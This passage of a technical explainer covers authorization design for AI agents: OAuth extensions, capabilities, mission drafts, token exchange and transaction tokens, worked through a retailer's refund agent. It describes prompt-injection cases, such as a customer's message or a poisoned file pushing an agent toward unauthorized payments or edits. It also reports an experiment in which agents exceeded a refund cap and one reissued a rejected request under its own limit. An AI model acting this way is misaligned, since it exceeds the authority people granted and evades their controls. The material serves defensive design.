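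*An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a team in a hurry connects a purchasing agent through an existing service account, a login meant for programs, with broad permissions. The agent runs unattended, and after two weeks auditors find orders outside company policy, contracts awarded without competition and changed supplier bank details. The account's permissions allowed all of these actions. Bradshaw's remedy includes a named sponsor and a bounded mandate, which correspond to the grantor and limits of delegated authority. Because the case is hypothetical, it doesn't show how common the problem is.

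An unclear instruction can leave it uncertain how much authority someone has granted. If Dana writes "refund the delivery charge for Ms Weber" and Ms Weber has two recent orders, Dana has authorized one refund but has not said which order it is for. The agent can look up both orders, but it has no authority to pick one and pay. In Biometric Update's story about Emily, the assistant asks her to choose if two dashboards match, then shows her what it will submit. Her confirmation covers only that request and expires if unused.

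Almost every instruction is unclear in some respect, and an agent that asked about every unclear point would be useless. Fisher and Galluzzo's NIST blog post *Back to the Future* (August 2026) warns that people who face too many approval requests learn to click "allow" without thinking. A workable rule is for the agent to ask only when the possible readings of an instruction differ in at least one of the eight parts. For example, if Ms Weber has only one order, Dana's wording leaves no doubt about the object, so the agent need not ask about it.

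### The case for capabilities

Hardy drew a more radical conclusion from the billing file. In most systems, a program learns a file's name separately from getting permission to write to it, and the Tymshare user exploited that separation. A *capability*, in Hardy's sense, is an unforgeable reference that both names one resource and carries the right to use it.

With capabilities, the compiler would have held one reference to the statistics file, and the user would have supplied another for the debugging output. A user without access to the billing file could not have supplied a reference to it. The compiler would not have needed file names, and the operating system would not have needed to check permissions when the compiler wrote. *Confused Deputy*, a set of lecture slides from UT Austin, attributes the failure to *ambient authority*, which is power that a program's requests use without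 the program selecting it. The slides compare capabilities to file descriptors, which programmers already use. A file descriptor is the handle an operating system gives a program for an open file.

Mark Miller, a computer scientist, later carried these ideas into programming languages. The refund agent makes a strong case for them. Dana's approval would create a reference to one refund of 80 euros on order 4417, payable to the customer's card and usable once. The agent would receive that reference and no `refunds:write` token. The customer's message could still persuade the model to try to send 8,000 euros to another account, but the agent would have no way to do it. Because the bad request couldn't reach the payment service, no check would have to distinguish it from good ones. If a company issues only references that permit exactly what it means to authorize, reachability and delegated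 authority become the same thing.

Hardy also reported that before building such a system, he and his colleagues had feared that the references would fill most of the storage. The finished systems ran fast, and they were usually smaller than comparable ones with access lists because capabilities replaced many special-purpose mechanisms. He was describing products of his employer, Key Logic, but the argument about the billing file does not depend on their performance.

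He also warned that some systems combining capabilities with traditional mechanisms suffered more from the disadvantages of both than they gained from the advantages. A retailer would have such a mixture if it issued single-refund references while its payment service still accepted ordinary tokens. One broad token left in a file, like the one at PocketOS, would again let an agent do more than it was authorized to do.

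Even a pure system leaves some parts of a grant, such as its purpose, outside the reference. A reference that lets an agent read a customer's address works equally well whether the agent uses the address to send a replacement or to build a marketing list. The digital identity company SpruceID recommends in its *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026) that companies grant agents capabilities for specific purposes that people can understand. Recording the purpose helps a person decide whether to grant the capability and helps an auditor later, but the database that supplies the address still cannot detect how the agent uses it.

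Checking each reference separately also fails to enforce cumulative limits. Suppose the retailer allows each employee 500 euros of refunds a day, and Dana approves seven refunds of 80 euros each. Every reference is within her limit for a single refund, but the refunds total 560 euros. In a capability system, the reference can lead to a small program that keeps a running total and refuses the seventh refund. But that program uses facts that the reference does not contain to decide whether to allow the refund, so the retailer still needs an authority check and has only moved it behind the reference.

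### A delegation that the other side can verify

Capabilities limit what an agent can do. *Position*, a machine learning conference paper by South, Marro and colleagues (2025), proposes *authenticated delegation*, which lets a third-party service verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific human user, and that it has the permissions needed for specific actions.

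The design builds on OpenID Connect, the extension of OAuth that handles logins. The user logs in with an OpenID provider, the service that confirms the user's identity, and registers the agent there. The user then issues a delegation token that authorizes the agent to carry out limited tasks. The agent presents this token to other services, which can verify it with the provider. The token works somewhat like the power of attorney that a house buyer's lawyer reads.

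The paper compares two ways of letting an agent buy a flight. The user could put credit card details in the agent's instructions and tell it to respect a budget, but this relies entirely on the model behaving well and resisting attacks. The paper favors authorizing the agent to buy from particular booking services, which store the card and enforce a spending limit. The limit then holds whatever the model does, but the agent could still buy a ticket to the wrong city if the fare is below the limit.

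A token under this proposal can therefore carry most of the eight parts, but it protects the user only to the extent that the user or the company fills them in. The proposal also requires a specific human user, which fits Dana's case better than the nightly refund run, where a company grants the authority. The early prototypes that South and colleagues surveyed dealt mainly with authentication and basic scopes, and often relied on a single approval in the browser, as the retailer's agent does.

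### NIST's questions about delegation

NIST has treated most of this as unsettled. In February 2026 its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems with commercially available technology, published a concept paper for a possible project on agents. In that paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to handle delegation when an agent acts "on behalf of" someone, how an agent could prove its authority to perform a specific action, and how to give an agent only the access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will need. They ask separately how an agent might convey the intent of its actions.

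The center received about 650 responses, some of which addressed how intent relates to authority. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Human-Anchored Intent-Bound Delegation for AI Agents* (2026) proposes tying an agent's permissions to an intent declared by a person. This avoids the problem with the assistant that guessed what its tester wanted, but a declared intent gives the agent authority only if the person declaring it is entitled to decide.

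In the August blog post, which drew on these comments, Fisher and Galluzzo found that people commonly share their passwords with agents, and that companies often run agents under an employee's local account. The agent then acts as the employee and can reach everything the employee can, and the company cannot later tell which of them acted. Fisher and Galluzzo want each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and entitlements, bound to the user or system that operates it. This would provide the two identities that Thakker's intersection rule requires.

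On 27 October, Booth (2026) and colleagues from NIST and the research organization MITRE set out ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that one is to keep what an agent is permitted to do separate from what it decides to try. NIST says that stopping a confused deputy takes a combination of delegation, least privilege (giving an agent no more access than it needs), separation of policy from the agent, and deterministic access decisions. NIST therefore does not expect identity or narrow permissions alone to be enough.

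The principles do not yet answer the February questions, and NIST acknowledges that existing standards and technology do not fully meet all ten principles. The NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now has a summary of the comments, and the center invites further feedback with no deadline. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term an executive order of September 2026 requires federal agencies to use for AI.) NIST plans demonstrations for companies and consumers, followed by a practice guide with working examples.

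## Tying authority to a task

A payment service cannot enforce Dana's refund request as a plain sentence. A person or program has to turn it into a record with named fields, and someone with the authority to decide has to accept that record. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) explains that natural-language instructions are a poor access control because users make mistakes, attackers inject their own instructions, and free text is hard to audit. The paper proposes converting instructions into structured permissions that software can read and a person can review.

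### The refund as a structured grant

The scope on the agent's token is a single label:

```text
refunds:write
```

Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension published as RFC 9396, lets a program ask for something narrower. The program sends a field named `authorization_details`, which holds a list of JSON objects. Each object has a type, and each authorization server decides which types it accepts and what they mean. The retailer could define a type for single refunds, and the agent program could then request this:

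```json
{
  "authorization_details": [
    {
      "type": "order_refund",
      "actions": ["create"],
      "order_id": "4417",
      "amount": { "value": "80.00", "currency": "EUR" },
      "destination": "original_payment_method"
    }
  ]
}
```

If Dana approves, the authorization server puts these details in the agent's token, and the token that the tool server obtains for the payment service can carry them too. A payment service that reads the details can refuse a refund of 8,000 euros, a refund to a stranger's account or a refund on order 4418. The details do not stop the agent from paying the 80 euros twice before the token expires. To prevent that, the payment service has to record that the agent has used the grant.

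Either ordinary code or a language model could fill in the fields. If Dana clicks a refund button on the order's page and types 80, ordinary code can write the record. If she types a sentence to the agent, a model has to extract the values, and other text it has read can affect them. For example, it may put 8,000 in the amount field after reading the customer's messages. The main safeguard is then Dana's attention to the consent page. A fixed 200-euro cap at the authorization server would catch that error, but not a wrong amount below the cap.

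Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, raise two objections to Rich Authorization Requests. First, the extension has no way to represent a task, so each call needs its own approval, and people who face a stream of approvals switch on automatic acceptance. Second, some values do not exist yet when the user approves. If someone asks an agent to pay a quarter of a bank balance, the amount depends on the balance the bank's server later reports. Neither objection affects Dana's refund, which takes one call with known values, but both would apply if she asked the agent to refund the delivery charge on all of Ms Weber's late orders.

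### An approved task as an object

An entry in `authorization_details` can set a ceiling instead of an exact amount, so one approval can cover many calls, but OAuth still has no record of the task those calls serve. *Mission-Bound Authorization for OAuth 2.0* (McGuinness, 2026) points out that every token can be valid and every request within scope while nothing checks whether the agent is still pursuing the approved task. The draft proposes storing the approved task as an object, called a *mission*, and tying every token to it. Another draft, IETF's *AAP for OAuth 2.0* (2026), similarly aims to bind tokens to specific tasks and declared purposes.

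McGuinness's text, a work in progress dated 6 July 2026, addresses tasks that span several tokens or requests. For a single request, a mission would add overhead without benefit, so Dana's refund does not need one. The manager's grant for the recalled batch, with its limit of 50 euros per order until Friday, is a better fit.

The agent program begins by sending the authorization server a *mission intent*, which must contain a goal in plain language, the servers that the task needs and an expiry time. It can also contain limits stated in words, criteria for success, a purpose and a concrete proposal for the permissions. The program sends the intent directly because a request that passes through the manager's browser is easier to tamper with. The authorization server must treat the whole intent as an untrusted proposal. The draft does not specify how the program turns the manager's sentence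 into the intent.

From the intent, the authorization server derives an *authority set*, a list of entries in the RFC 9396 format. For the recall, the list might have one entry:

```json
{
  "type": "mission_resource_access",
  "resource": "https://tools.retailer.example/mcp",
  "actions": ["create_refund"],
  "constraints": {
    "max_amount": { "amount": "50.00", "currency": "EUR" },
    "recall_batch": "B-212",
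    "destination": "original_payment_method"
  }
}
```

The draft defines `max_amount` and four other common limits. The retailer would define the batch and destination limits itself, and a tool server that follows the draft must refuse the request if it cannot enforce one of them.

The authorization server can produce this list in two ways. It can narrow the permissions the agent program proposed, in which case the same intent under the same version of the company's policy must always give the same list. Or it can generate the list from free text, perhaps with a model, in which case the result may vary. McGuinness recommends narrowing where systems from different vendors have to agree. In either case, the purpose and success criteria are there for the person who approves and for auditors, and must not influence the permissions.

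Next, the authorization server authenticates the manager and displays the derived list. The goal alone is not enough, because the list may not reflect it. The approver need not be the person the agent acts for, so the manager could approve a mission that the agent carries out for Dana. The draft records only one approver, so a company that requires two signatures has to track the second elsewhere.

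When the manager approves, the authorization server computes two hashes, short values that change if the underlying data changes. `intent_hash` covers the task, and `authority_hash` covers the list of permissions. An auditor can recompute them to detect later changes to the record. The hashes do not prove that the manager understood the list or that the screen displayed it correctly. If a faulty page showed a limit of 50 euros while the server recorded 500, `authority_hash` would still match the record.

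The mission is now active, so the agent can obtain tokens under it. Each token carries the permissions or a narrower version of them, along with the mission's identifier and `authority_hash`. A narrower version may remove actions or tighten limits, but it must not drop a limit, because a missing limit counts as the widest possible one. No token may outlast the mission. In McGuinness's examples, tokens last five minutes.

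The manager or an administrator can revoke the mission without holding any of its tokens, and the authorization server then stops issuing or renewing them. A token the agent already has keeps working until it expires, unless the tool server checks the mission's status with the authorization server on each request. Revocation does not reverse refunds the agent has already made.

### What a mission leaves unchecked

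McGuinness states that the draft governs how tokens are issued and "does not evaluate individual actions". An agent that takes consequential actions needs a second layer to check each call. The draft leaves that layer to a separate specification.

In the recall, the 50 euro ceiling applies to each refund, so the agent could refund 50 euros on the same order ten times. The draft can limit how often the authorization server issues tokens, but the agent can make many refunds with one token. The draft leaves budgets and limits on the number of calls to an experimental companion draft. The permissions also don't restrict how an agent combines them. In McGuinness's example, they can allow an agent to read secrets and write documents, but they cannot forbid it from writing the secrets into the documents.

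The limits in a token also have no effect unless a server reads them. If the retailer's tool server and payment service still checked only scopes, they would find `refunds:write` and pay out 8,000 euros as before. One part of McGuinness's draft has the receiving server compare arguments with the limits, and another part has the separate layer do it, so a company that adopts the draft has to decide which component will make the comparison.

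### Three ways to derive the limits

Three research systems turn a request into a set of limits, a step the draft leaves open. In PAuth, designed by Sharma and colleagues, each server derives the expected calls from the text of the task. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a short-lived *intent certificate* that narrows an agent's standing permissions for one request. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) presents CapScope, which fixes a coding agent's permissions before the agent reads any file that an outsider may have written. The teams used different tasks and models, so their results can't be used to rank the designs.

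| | PAuth | Intent certificates | CapScope |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the limits come from | Signed task text and tool descriptions | The user's message | The user's request and the names of files |
| Unwanted actions that took effect | 0 of 634 | 0 of 198, but 40 became drafts | At least one in 3 of 75 runs |
| Legitimate tasks completed | 100 of 100 with detailed wording, 71 of 100 with the original wording | 0 of 108, but 36 became drafts | 68 of 75 |

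#### PAuth

The user signs the text of the task, and every server involved receives a copy. A model on each server translates the text into a short program in a restricted form of Python. Ordinary code then extracts the part of the program that determines which call that server should expect. Sharma and colleagues call this part a *slice*.

The main example is a request to pay a quarter of a credit card balance from a bank account if the balance is over 1,000 dollars. The card company's server reports a balance of 1,200 dollars and signs the figure. The bank's server verifies the signature, confirms that the balance is over 1,000 dollars, divides it by four and accepts a payment of 300 dollars to the card company. If the agent tries to pay 301 dollars, or to pay someone else, the bank asks the user.

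This handles values that do not yet exist when the task is approved. Dana could ask for a refund of the delivery charge on order 4417, and the payment service would accept only the charge that the order system had signed. Translation costs 0.2 to 3.8 US cents per task, and each server has to do its own. Each server also sees the full text of the task, including the parts that concern other servers.

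The researchers created the 634 unwanted calls by changing amounts and recipients, substituting tools or skipping conditions. The calls therefore test whether a server detects a departure from its slice, and the result on that point is strong. They are weaker evidence on whether the slice itself is correct. Two of the researchers inspected the slices for all 100 tasks and found them correct, but the team had first rewritten tasks that lacked a detail or referred to a file for instructions. In the original wording, 29 tasks had such gaps, and the servers asked the user to approve the calls.

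Sharma and colleagues argue that a translation error would nearly always block a legitimate call, because a wrong rule is unlikely to match an attacker's account number by chance. This is persuasive for random errors, but the agent and the server read the same sentence and tool descriptions, possibly with similar models, and may misread them in the same way. If both confuse euros with cents, the payment service's rule will permit the agent's mistaken payment of 8,000 euros.

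PAuth also does not establish whether the user was entitled to make the request. If Dana requests 300 euros, the slice will contain that amount. Sharma and colleagues treat company-wide limits as a separate layer, so the retailer would still have to enforce its 200-euro rule.

#### Intent certificates

Zhu and Wang put a gateway between the agent and the business system. The gateway classifies the user's message as a kind of operation, such as reading, creating or deleting, and records this in a certificate, along with which items the message concerns and how large the effect may be. It hides tools that the request does not need and compares each proposed call with the certificate. A certificate can only remove permissions that the agent already has, so even a badly mistaken one cannot take the agent beyond its standing permissions, though it may allow far more than the user asked for.

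In the main test, three open-weight models wrote certificates and proposed calls for 34 tasks, three times each. No unwanted action took effect, but no legitimate task was completed, and a gateway that refused everything would have scored the same. Malformed calls accounted for 67 of the 108 legitimate trials, so the result reflects the prototype and its models at least as much as the idea. The certificates were added to an existing gateway, OpenPort, which saves many changes as drafts for a person to review. Zhu and Wang did not test OpenPort alone with these models, so the certificates' contribution is unknown.

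In a separate test of 55 requests, the models identified the kind of operation in 73 to 85 percent of cases but the exact items in only 18 to 58 percent. Of the 40 unwanted drafts, 24 contained an inflated amount that the certificate had not properly limited. A model at the retailer could make the same mistake by recognizing that Dana wants a refund but failing to limit it to 80 euros. Stronger models may do better. Zhu and Wang also rescored the trials with stricter checks on limits, which they wrote after seeing the failures. This eliminated all 40 unwanted drafts but reduced the number of legitimate drafts from 36 to 15.

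#### CapScope

Bouras and colleagues give a model only the developer's request and the project's file names. The model proposes which files the agent may read or change and which commands it may run. Ordinary code validates and freezes the proposal before the agent opens any files. Text in a file can still lead the agent to attempt something harmful, as happened in 34 of 75 runs, but it cannot add a permission. These permissions are not capabilities in Hardy's sense, because the agent still names a file and the surrounding program looks up whether to allow the access.

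The early freeze accounts for only part of the improvement. In one comparison, the team also wrote a policy for the specific task before the agent read any files, but applied it to every helper program the agent used. The injected action took effect in 33 of 75 runs, compared with 47 with no policy. CapScope gave each helper only the permissions for its own step, and the number fell to 3. For example, a helper that read poisoned test output could run tests but not edit source code.

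Freezing Dana's limits before the agent reads the customer's messages would similarly keep the stranger's bank account out of the grant. The retailer could go further and have one program read messages and another make refunds.

With CapScope, the agent completed 68 of 75 repairs, four fewer than with no policy. Two of the seven failures happened because the initial grant lacked a permission the repair needed. Runs averaged 316 seconds, compared with 145 with no policy, partly because the agent kept retrying actions the program had refused. The evidence comes from five small Python repairs with one model, and the researchers did not test malicious file names, which the model sees before the freeze.

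### Matching a task to existing scopes

More modestly, a company can keep its existing scopes and grant an agent only those that the current task needs. In Outshift by Cisco's *ASTRA*, the authorization server compares the meaning of the task with the scopes that the agent requests and issues a token with the smallest sufficient set. The researchers found no existing data for testing this, so they generated tasks paired with appropriate and inappropriate scope requests. In their experiments, models could do some of this matching, but their ability was limited, particularly when a task needed many scopes.

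*CAPMAS* (2026) used the ASTRA data and a second dataset to test a small model that matches requests with descriptions of tools. The model retrieved the right bundle of privileges for about 91 percent of requests, choosing at most 10 of 3,176 tools per request. Even with the company's tools known in advance and only the requests new, about one request in eleven would start with the wrong privileges.

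Perfect matching would not have stopped the 8,000 euro refund, because Dana's task needs `refunds:write` and the agent's token had only that scope. Matching helps when an agent requests access unrelated to its task, such as payroll access during a refund.

*Task based authorization*, a guide to the OpenFGA authorization system, treats a task as an identity with its own permissions. The application checks whether the user has access and then, separately, whether the task does. At the retailer, this would add a third set, the refunds that belong to the task (T), to Dana's entitlements (U) and the agent's entitlements (G). The payment service would then accept only refunds in U ∩ G ∩ T. Unlike the other two sets, T depends on what Dana asks for.

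### When the derived limit is wrong

Someone or something still has to decide what belongs in T. If a model decides and gets it wrong, every later check enforces the error. A payment service with a recorded limit of 800 euros for Dana's refund will allow 800 euros, even if the limit should have been lower. If the model makes the limit too narrow, as in the two failed repairs under CapScope, the agent has to stop or ask for more authority.

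*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) describes the opposite approach. The researchers supplied the permitted actions and resources for each test task in advance, and the model could not write or expand them. The service checked every combination of action and resource before carrying it out. This prevents the model's errors from affecting what is permitted, but someone must anticipate the task. The researchers did not try to infer permissions from a user's words.

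Refunds suit this approach because they come in a few known forms. The retailer could write a template that allows one payment of up to 200 euros, to the original payment method, on an order assigned to the person asking. The agent's model would fill in the order number and the amount, and ordinary code would reject any number that does not appear in Dana's message. Her message contains only the numbers 80 and 4417, and 4,417 euros is over the 200-euro limit, so the only amount that could pass is 80 euros.

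A request to sort out Ms Weber's complaint does not fit a template as easily, because nobody knows at the start whether it calls for a refund, a replacement or an apology. For open-ended tasks, McGuinness recommends limits that hold throughout the work instead of a list of every item. In the draft's example, an agent reconciles a customer's ledger. Nobody can list the invoices in advance, but each must belong to that customer and stay below a set amount.

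The retailer could likewise let the agent act only on Ms Weber's orders, refund at most 50 euros in total and message only her. The protection this gives depends on the worst action it still permits. The agent could refund 50 euros when an apology would have been enough, so the problem with scopes remains on a smaller scale.

### The author's own case against missions

The draft's author has also argued against putting missions into OAuth, partly because so much would depend on the authorization server. Besides issuing tokens, it would store approvals, track the state of every task and determine what each task permits. An attacker who took control of it could rewrite those records. The team that runs a company's logins also seldom knows when a recall has ended or a dispute has closed. The draft reduces the dependence somewhat by letting servers check tokens without contacting the authorization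 server, but with five-minute tokens, an outage would still halt the recall refunds within minutes.

The author also doubts that missions belong in OAuth. Job schedulers and workflow systems also need information about what a task permits, and some of them never handle an OAuth token. The proposed alternative is a separate authority service that OAuth servers, gateways and schedulers can all query. It would let the people who understand the work maintain the record, but it would be another service that has to stay available, and turning requests into permissions would be just as difficult.

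The most serious objection is that a task description may not settle which permissions the task needs. A request to schedule a meeting with the engineering team might require only a calendar entry and an email, or it might also require access to everyone's calendars, a room booking and a note in the customer database. A standard format can record either reading, but it cannot determine which one the user meant. The draft would have the authorization server display the permissions and, preferably, derive them by narrowing an explicit proposal. Displaying the permissions makes the choice visible and narrowing makes it repeatable, but the choice may still be wrong, and a manager who cannot interpret the list may approve it anyway.

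Agents also change their plans as they work. An agent approved to use calendars, email and customer records may discover that a scheduling tool also needs document storage, which requires a new approval. The author expects that such interruptions could lead people to request broad permissions from the start, which would defeat the purpose of tying authority to a task. Limits like those in the ledger example reduce the interruptions as long as the unexpected step stays within them.

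XACML, an older policy language, could express the right rules but was too complex for most companies to maintain. The draft is narrower. It standardizes the form of the permissions and a few common limits, but not how to derive the permissions from a task, so two companies could exchange mission tokens and still derive different permissions from the same task.

Despite these objections, the author concludes that a company with limits and revocation for each task is often better off than one without them. The author also sees the OAuth version as a practical step for companies that already rely on OAuth. The most cautious alternative in the critique gives agents almost no lasting authority and requires a new credential for each step and frequent approvals. This suits irreversible actions and regulated work, but it makes an agent much less useful for long tasks.

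The retailer can use different methods for different tasks. A single-use grant in the RFC 9396 format is enough for Dana's refund. For the recall, the manager will not want to approve hundreds of refunds one at a time, so it makes sense to combine a mission with a check on each refund that also counts what the agent has already paid on that order.

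## Passing authority through chains of agents and services

Suppose the retailer splits its refund agent in two so that the program reading customers' messages no longer handles money. The refund agent still takes Dana's request and looks up order 4417, but it then asks a second program, the payment agent, to make the refund. The payment agent calls the payment service directly.

This chain starts with Dana's login, her 200-euro limit and her request for 80 euros, but none of these is passed along automatically. If the refund agent sends only "refund 8,000 euros on order 4417", the payment agent can identify the sender as another of the company's programs, but not who is behind the request. The payment service has even less information, because the only credential it receives is the payment agent's.

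### Impersonation and delegation

OAuth has had a way to carry some of this information since January 2020. Under RFC 8693, *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, 2020), a program gives the authorization server a token it holds and receives a new one for the next service. The standard distinguishes *impersonation* from *delegation*. In impersonation, the new token identifies only Dana, so the payment service cannot tell the payment agent from her. In delegation, the payment agent keeps its own identity, and the token shows that it is acting for Dana.

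In the retailer's chain, the refund agent first obtains a token addressed to the payment agent. The payment agent sends this to the authorization server as the `subject_token`, which identifies Dana, together with an `actor_token` that identifies itself. The server can combine the two. Without its timestamps, the result might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.retailer.example",
  "aud": "https://payments.retailer.example",
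  "sub": "dana",
  "scope": "refunds:write",
  "act": {
    "sub": "payment-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "refund-agent"
    }
  }
}
```

`sub` identifies Dana, as it did in the refund agent's original token. The outer `act` (actor) entry names the program now making the request, and the nested entry names the program that handed over the work. An impersonation token would have no `act` field, and the payment service's log would show a refund by Dana. The authorization server chooses which kind of token to issue, so a payment service that needs to identify agents must require the `act` field.

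The token thus identifies Dana as the user, the payment agent as the caller and the refund agent as the actor before it. RFC 8693 restricts access decisions to the token's top-level fields and the current actor, and includes earlier actors for information only. Under the standard, the payment service therefore cannot refuse a request on the grounds that the refund agent has been reading strangers' messages. The authorization server would have to apply such a rule when it exchanges the token. The payment service also depends on that server for the whole history, since the standard does not require each agent to sign its own step.

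Another field, `may_act`, names a party that may become the actor for someone. It can express the power to pass authority on, which is one of the eight parts of a grant, but the token still sets no limit on the amount.

Several proposals try to fill gaps in the record itself. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) objects that the standard allows nested actors but has no common rules for extending a chain, validating it or deciding who may see it. It proposes six profiles, which differ partly in how much of the chain they disclose. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes one way to describe actors across token formats, including what type of entity each actor is. An earlier draft on authorization "on behalf of" users, now expired, focused on the start of the chain and would have had the user's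 consent name the specific agent.

### Authority that can only shrink

*Attenuation* is the rule that authority may only shrink as one party passes it to another. Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, define it precisely. They describe a grant by its purpose p, the labels L of the data it covers, the operations O it allows, the destinations S to which data may go, and the number d of further handovers it permits. A parent grant may produce a child grant only if all of these hold:

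```text
purpose:       p(child) lies within p(parent)
data labels:   L(child) ⊆ L(parent)
operations:    O(child) ⊆ O(parent)
destinations:  S(child) ⊆ S(parent)
handovers:     d(child) < d(parent)
```

The retailer would add that the child's amount may not exceed the parent's. If Dana's original grant allows one refund of 80 euros, the refund agent cannot give the payment agent authority to refund 8,000. Because the rule is transitive, checking each child against its own parent ensures that the last agent in a chain has no more authority than the first.

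Token exchange allows attenuation, but Jones leaves each authorization server to decide whether the new token is narrower than the old one. A careless request can also produce a broad token, because requesting several scopes at several services means requesting every scope at every service. If the payment agent requests `orders:read` and `refunds:write` at both the order system and the payment service, it is requesting all four combinations. The exchange doesn't link the new token to the old one, so revoking the refund agent's token stops the payment agent's token only if the retailer has built that link itself.

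Like single-refund references, attenuation does not limit totals. If the refund agent passed its 80-euro limit to two payment agents, together they could pay 160 euros. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, tested a similar situation with live models. Five agents in different service roles dealt in turn with the same simulated customer. Each could approve up to 20 dollars, and company policy capped the customer's total at 40 dollars a quarter.

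In 47 of 60 runs, the agents broke the cap through payments that were each within their limits. The setup encouraged this because the cap appeared only in a searchable handbook, no software enforced it, and the customer did not mention earlier payments. Not knowing the total explains only part of the result. In 33 of the 48 runs that exceeded the cap by any route, the agent that crossed it could already see the running total.

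The researchers then added a check on the total at the point of payment, and all 20 new runs, which used one model, stayed within the cap. In some of these runs, however, an agent in another role bypassed finance's rejection of a request by reissuing it under its own approval limit. The new check did not block the request because the total stayed below 40 dollars.

### Why a server may not forward the token it receives

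A Model Context Protocol (MCP) tool server must reject any token whose `aud` (audience) field names another server. To make this possible, the protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* require the client to name the intended server when it requests a token, but this works only if the authorization server supports it.

Suppose the retailer's agent also uses an outside company's tool server to track parcels, and that server receives a token with each call. If the payment service accepted the same token, the parcel company, or anyone who broke into its systems, could use it to make refunds. The payment service prevents this by checking the token's audience. Forwarding the agent's token through a tool server works only if the service behind it drops that check, which is the main reason the protocol forbids forwarding. Forwarding would also hide the tool server, since the token identifies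 the agent and the user but not the server. Kasselman and colleagues also call forwarding an anti-pattern that makes theft and movement between systems easier.

With a separate token for each step, the payment service can verify that the authorization server issued the token for it. It still cannot verify that Dana requested the refund. It also may not be able to verify that the right program is calling, because anyone who steals an ordinary token can present it to the server named in the token's audience. Two other OAuth standards, RFC 8705 and RFC 9449, address theft by binding a token to a cryptographic key that the caller must prove it holds.

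These rules protect only the servers that apply them. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) cites a survey of 7,973 live remote MCP servers in which more than 40 percent offered tools with no authentication. The survey's tests of 119 servers that used OAuth found at least one authentication flaw in each.

### Transaction tokens

A payment service may itself consist of several programs, such as a fraud check, a ledger and a connection to the bank. If they pass an access token among themselves, an attacker who finds it in a log can use it to start a new refund for a larger amount. Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman (2026), in *Transaction Tokens*, replace it at the entrance with a token for a single transaction. The program at the entrance sends the access token and the details of the request to a special token service, which returns something like this, again without timestamps:

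```json
{
  "aud": "payments.retailer.example",
  "txn": "97c2e6d4-refund",
  "sub": "dana",
  "req_wl": "gateway.payments.retailer.example",
  "scope": "refund.create",
  "tctx": {
    "order_id": "4417",
    "amount_eur": "80.00",
    "destination": "original_payment_method"
  }
}
```

The `txn` field identifies the transaction, `req_wl` identifies the program that requested the token, and `tctx` holds details that must stay the same throughout the chain. Each internal program verifies the token and passes it on unchanged. MCP forbids this kind of forwarding for access tokens. It is less dangerous here because the token describes one refund and works only within one *trust domain*, a group of systems under common security controls. However, the last program in the chain has as much authority as the first because it holds the same token.

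The program that contacts the bank can now compare the payment with the token and refuse to send 8,000 euros if the token specifies 80. But it cannot check where the token's amount came from. The program at the entrance copies the details from the request it receives, so if the payment agent requested 8,000 euros instead of 80, the token may well specify 8,000, and its signature would protect that wrong amount from being changed.

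Like the single-refund grant, a transaction token can be used more than once until it expires, which should be within minutes. A program can reject repeats by storing each `txn` value, but Tulshibagwale and colleagues acknowledge that this is not always possible, for example when several copies of the program run without shared memory. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) adapts the design to agents and keeps the existing token type.

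### Going through the identity provider

A transaction token is valid only within its trust domain, but agents often need software that another company runs. Suppose the refund agent has to update a ticket in an outside helpdesk system that has its own authorization server. Dana would normally have to log in and approve the agent there too.

The Identity Assertion Authorization Grant removes that step when the helpdesk already trusts the retailer's identity provider, the service that handles staff logins. Dana logs in once, and the agent program receives a signed statement of her identity. The program exchanges the statement at the identity provider for a grant addressed to the helpdesk's authorization server. That server verifies the grant and issues an ordinary access token for the helpdesk. The Model Context Protocol's extension for companies, Enterprise-Managed Authorization, uses the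 same grant to connect agents to tool servers. When no login statement is available, Kasselman and colleagues point to identity chaining, a more general method that can start from an access token or a transaction token.

The grant shows the helpdesk that the retailer's identity provider vouches for Dana and issued a grant for this connection. It is weaker evidence of Dana's wishes than her approval on a consent page, because she may never have seen one. In effect, the retailer's administrators grant the connection. That suits a business, which owns the data and can cut off an agent for all staff at once, but an approval that covers everyone is even less specific to one ticket than Dana's own consent would be.

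### Where the standards stand

Two of these documents, on identity chaining and transaction tokens, are further along than the rest. According to the IETF's *OAuth Chaining/TxnTok Impl Status* (2026), its steering group had approved identity chaining by June, and the text was awaiting publication. The working group behind transaction tokens has reached consensus and planned to submit the text to the steering group in December 2026. Any draft expires after six months unless its authors publish a new version, so an expiry date does not mean that a draft was rejected.

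| Mechanism | Status |
|---|---|
| Token exchange with actor fields | Published standard, January 2020 |
| Audience checks and the ban on forwarding | In the MCP specification of 28 July 2026 |
| Identity chaining | Approved, awaiting publication in June 2026 |
| Transaction tokens | Working group consensus on revision 11, dated 30 July 2026 |
| Identity Assertion Authorization Grant | Working group draft, version 04 dated 21 May 2026 |
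| Enterprise-Managed Authorization | MCP extension that relies on the grant above |
| Actor chains (Prasad and colleagues) | Draft of 15 June 2026, valid until 17 December |
| Actor profile (McGuinness) | April 2026 version ran until 1 November |
| Transaction tokens for agents (Raut) | May 2026 version ran until 23 November |
| On-behalf-of authorization for AI agents | Expired |

### An experiment on losing the requester

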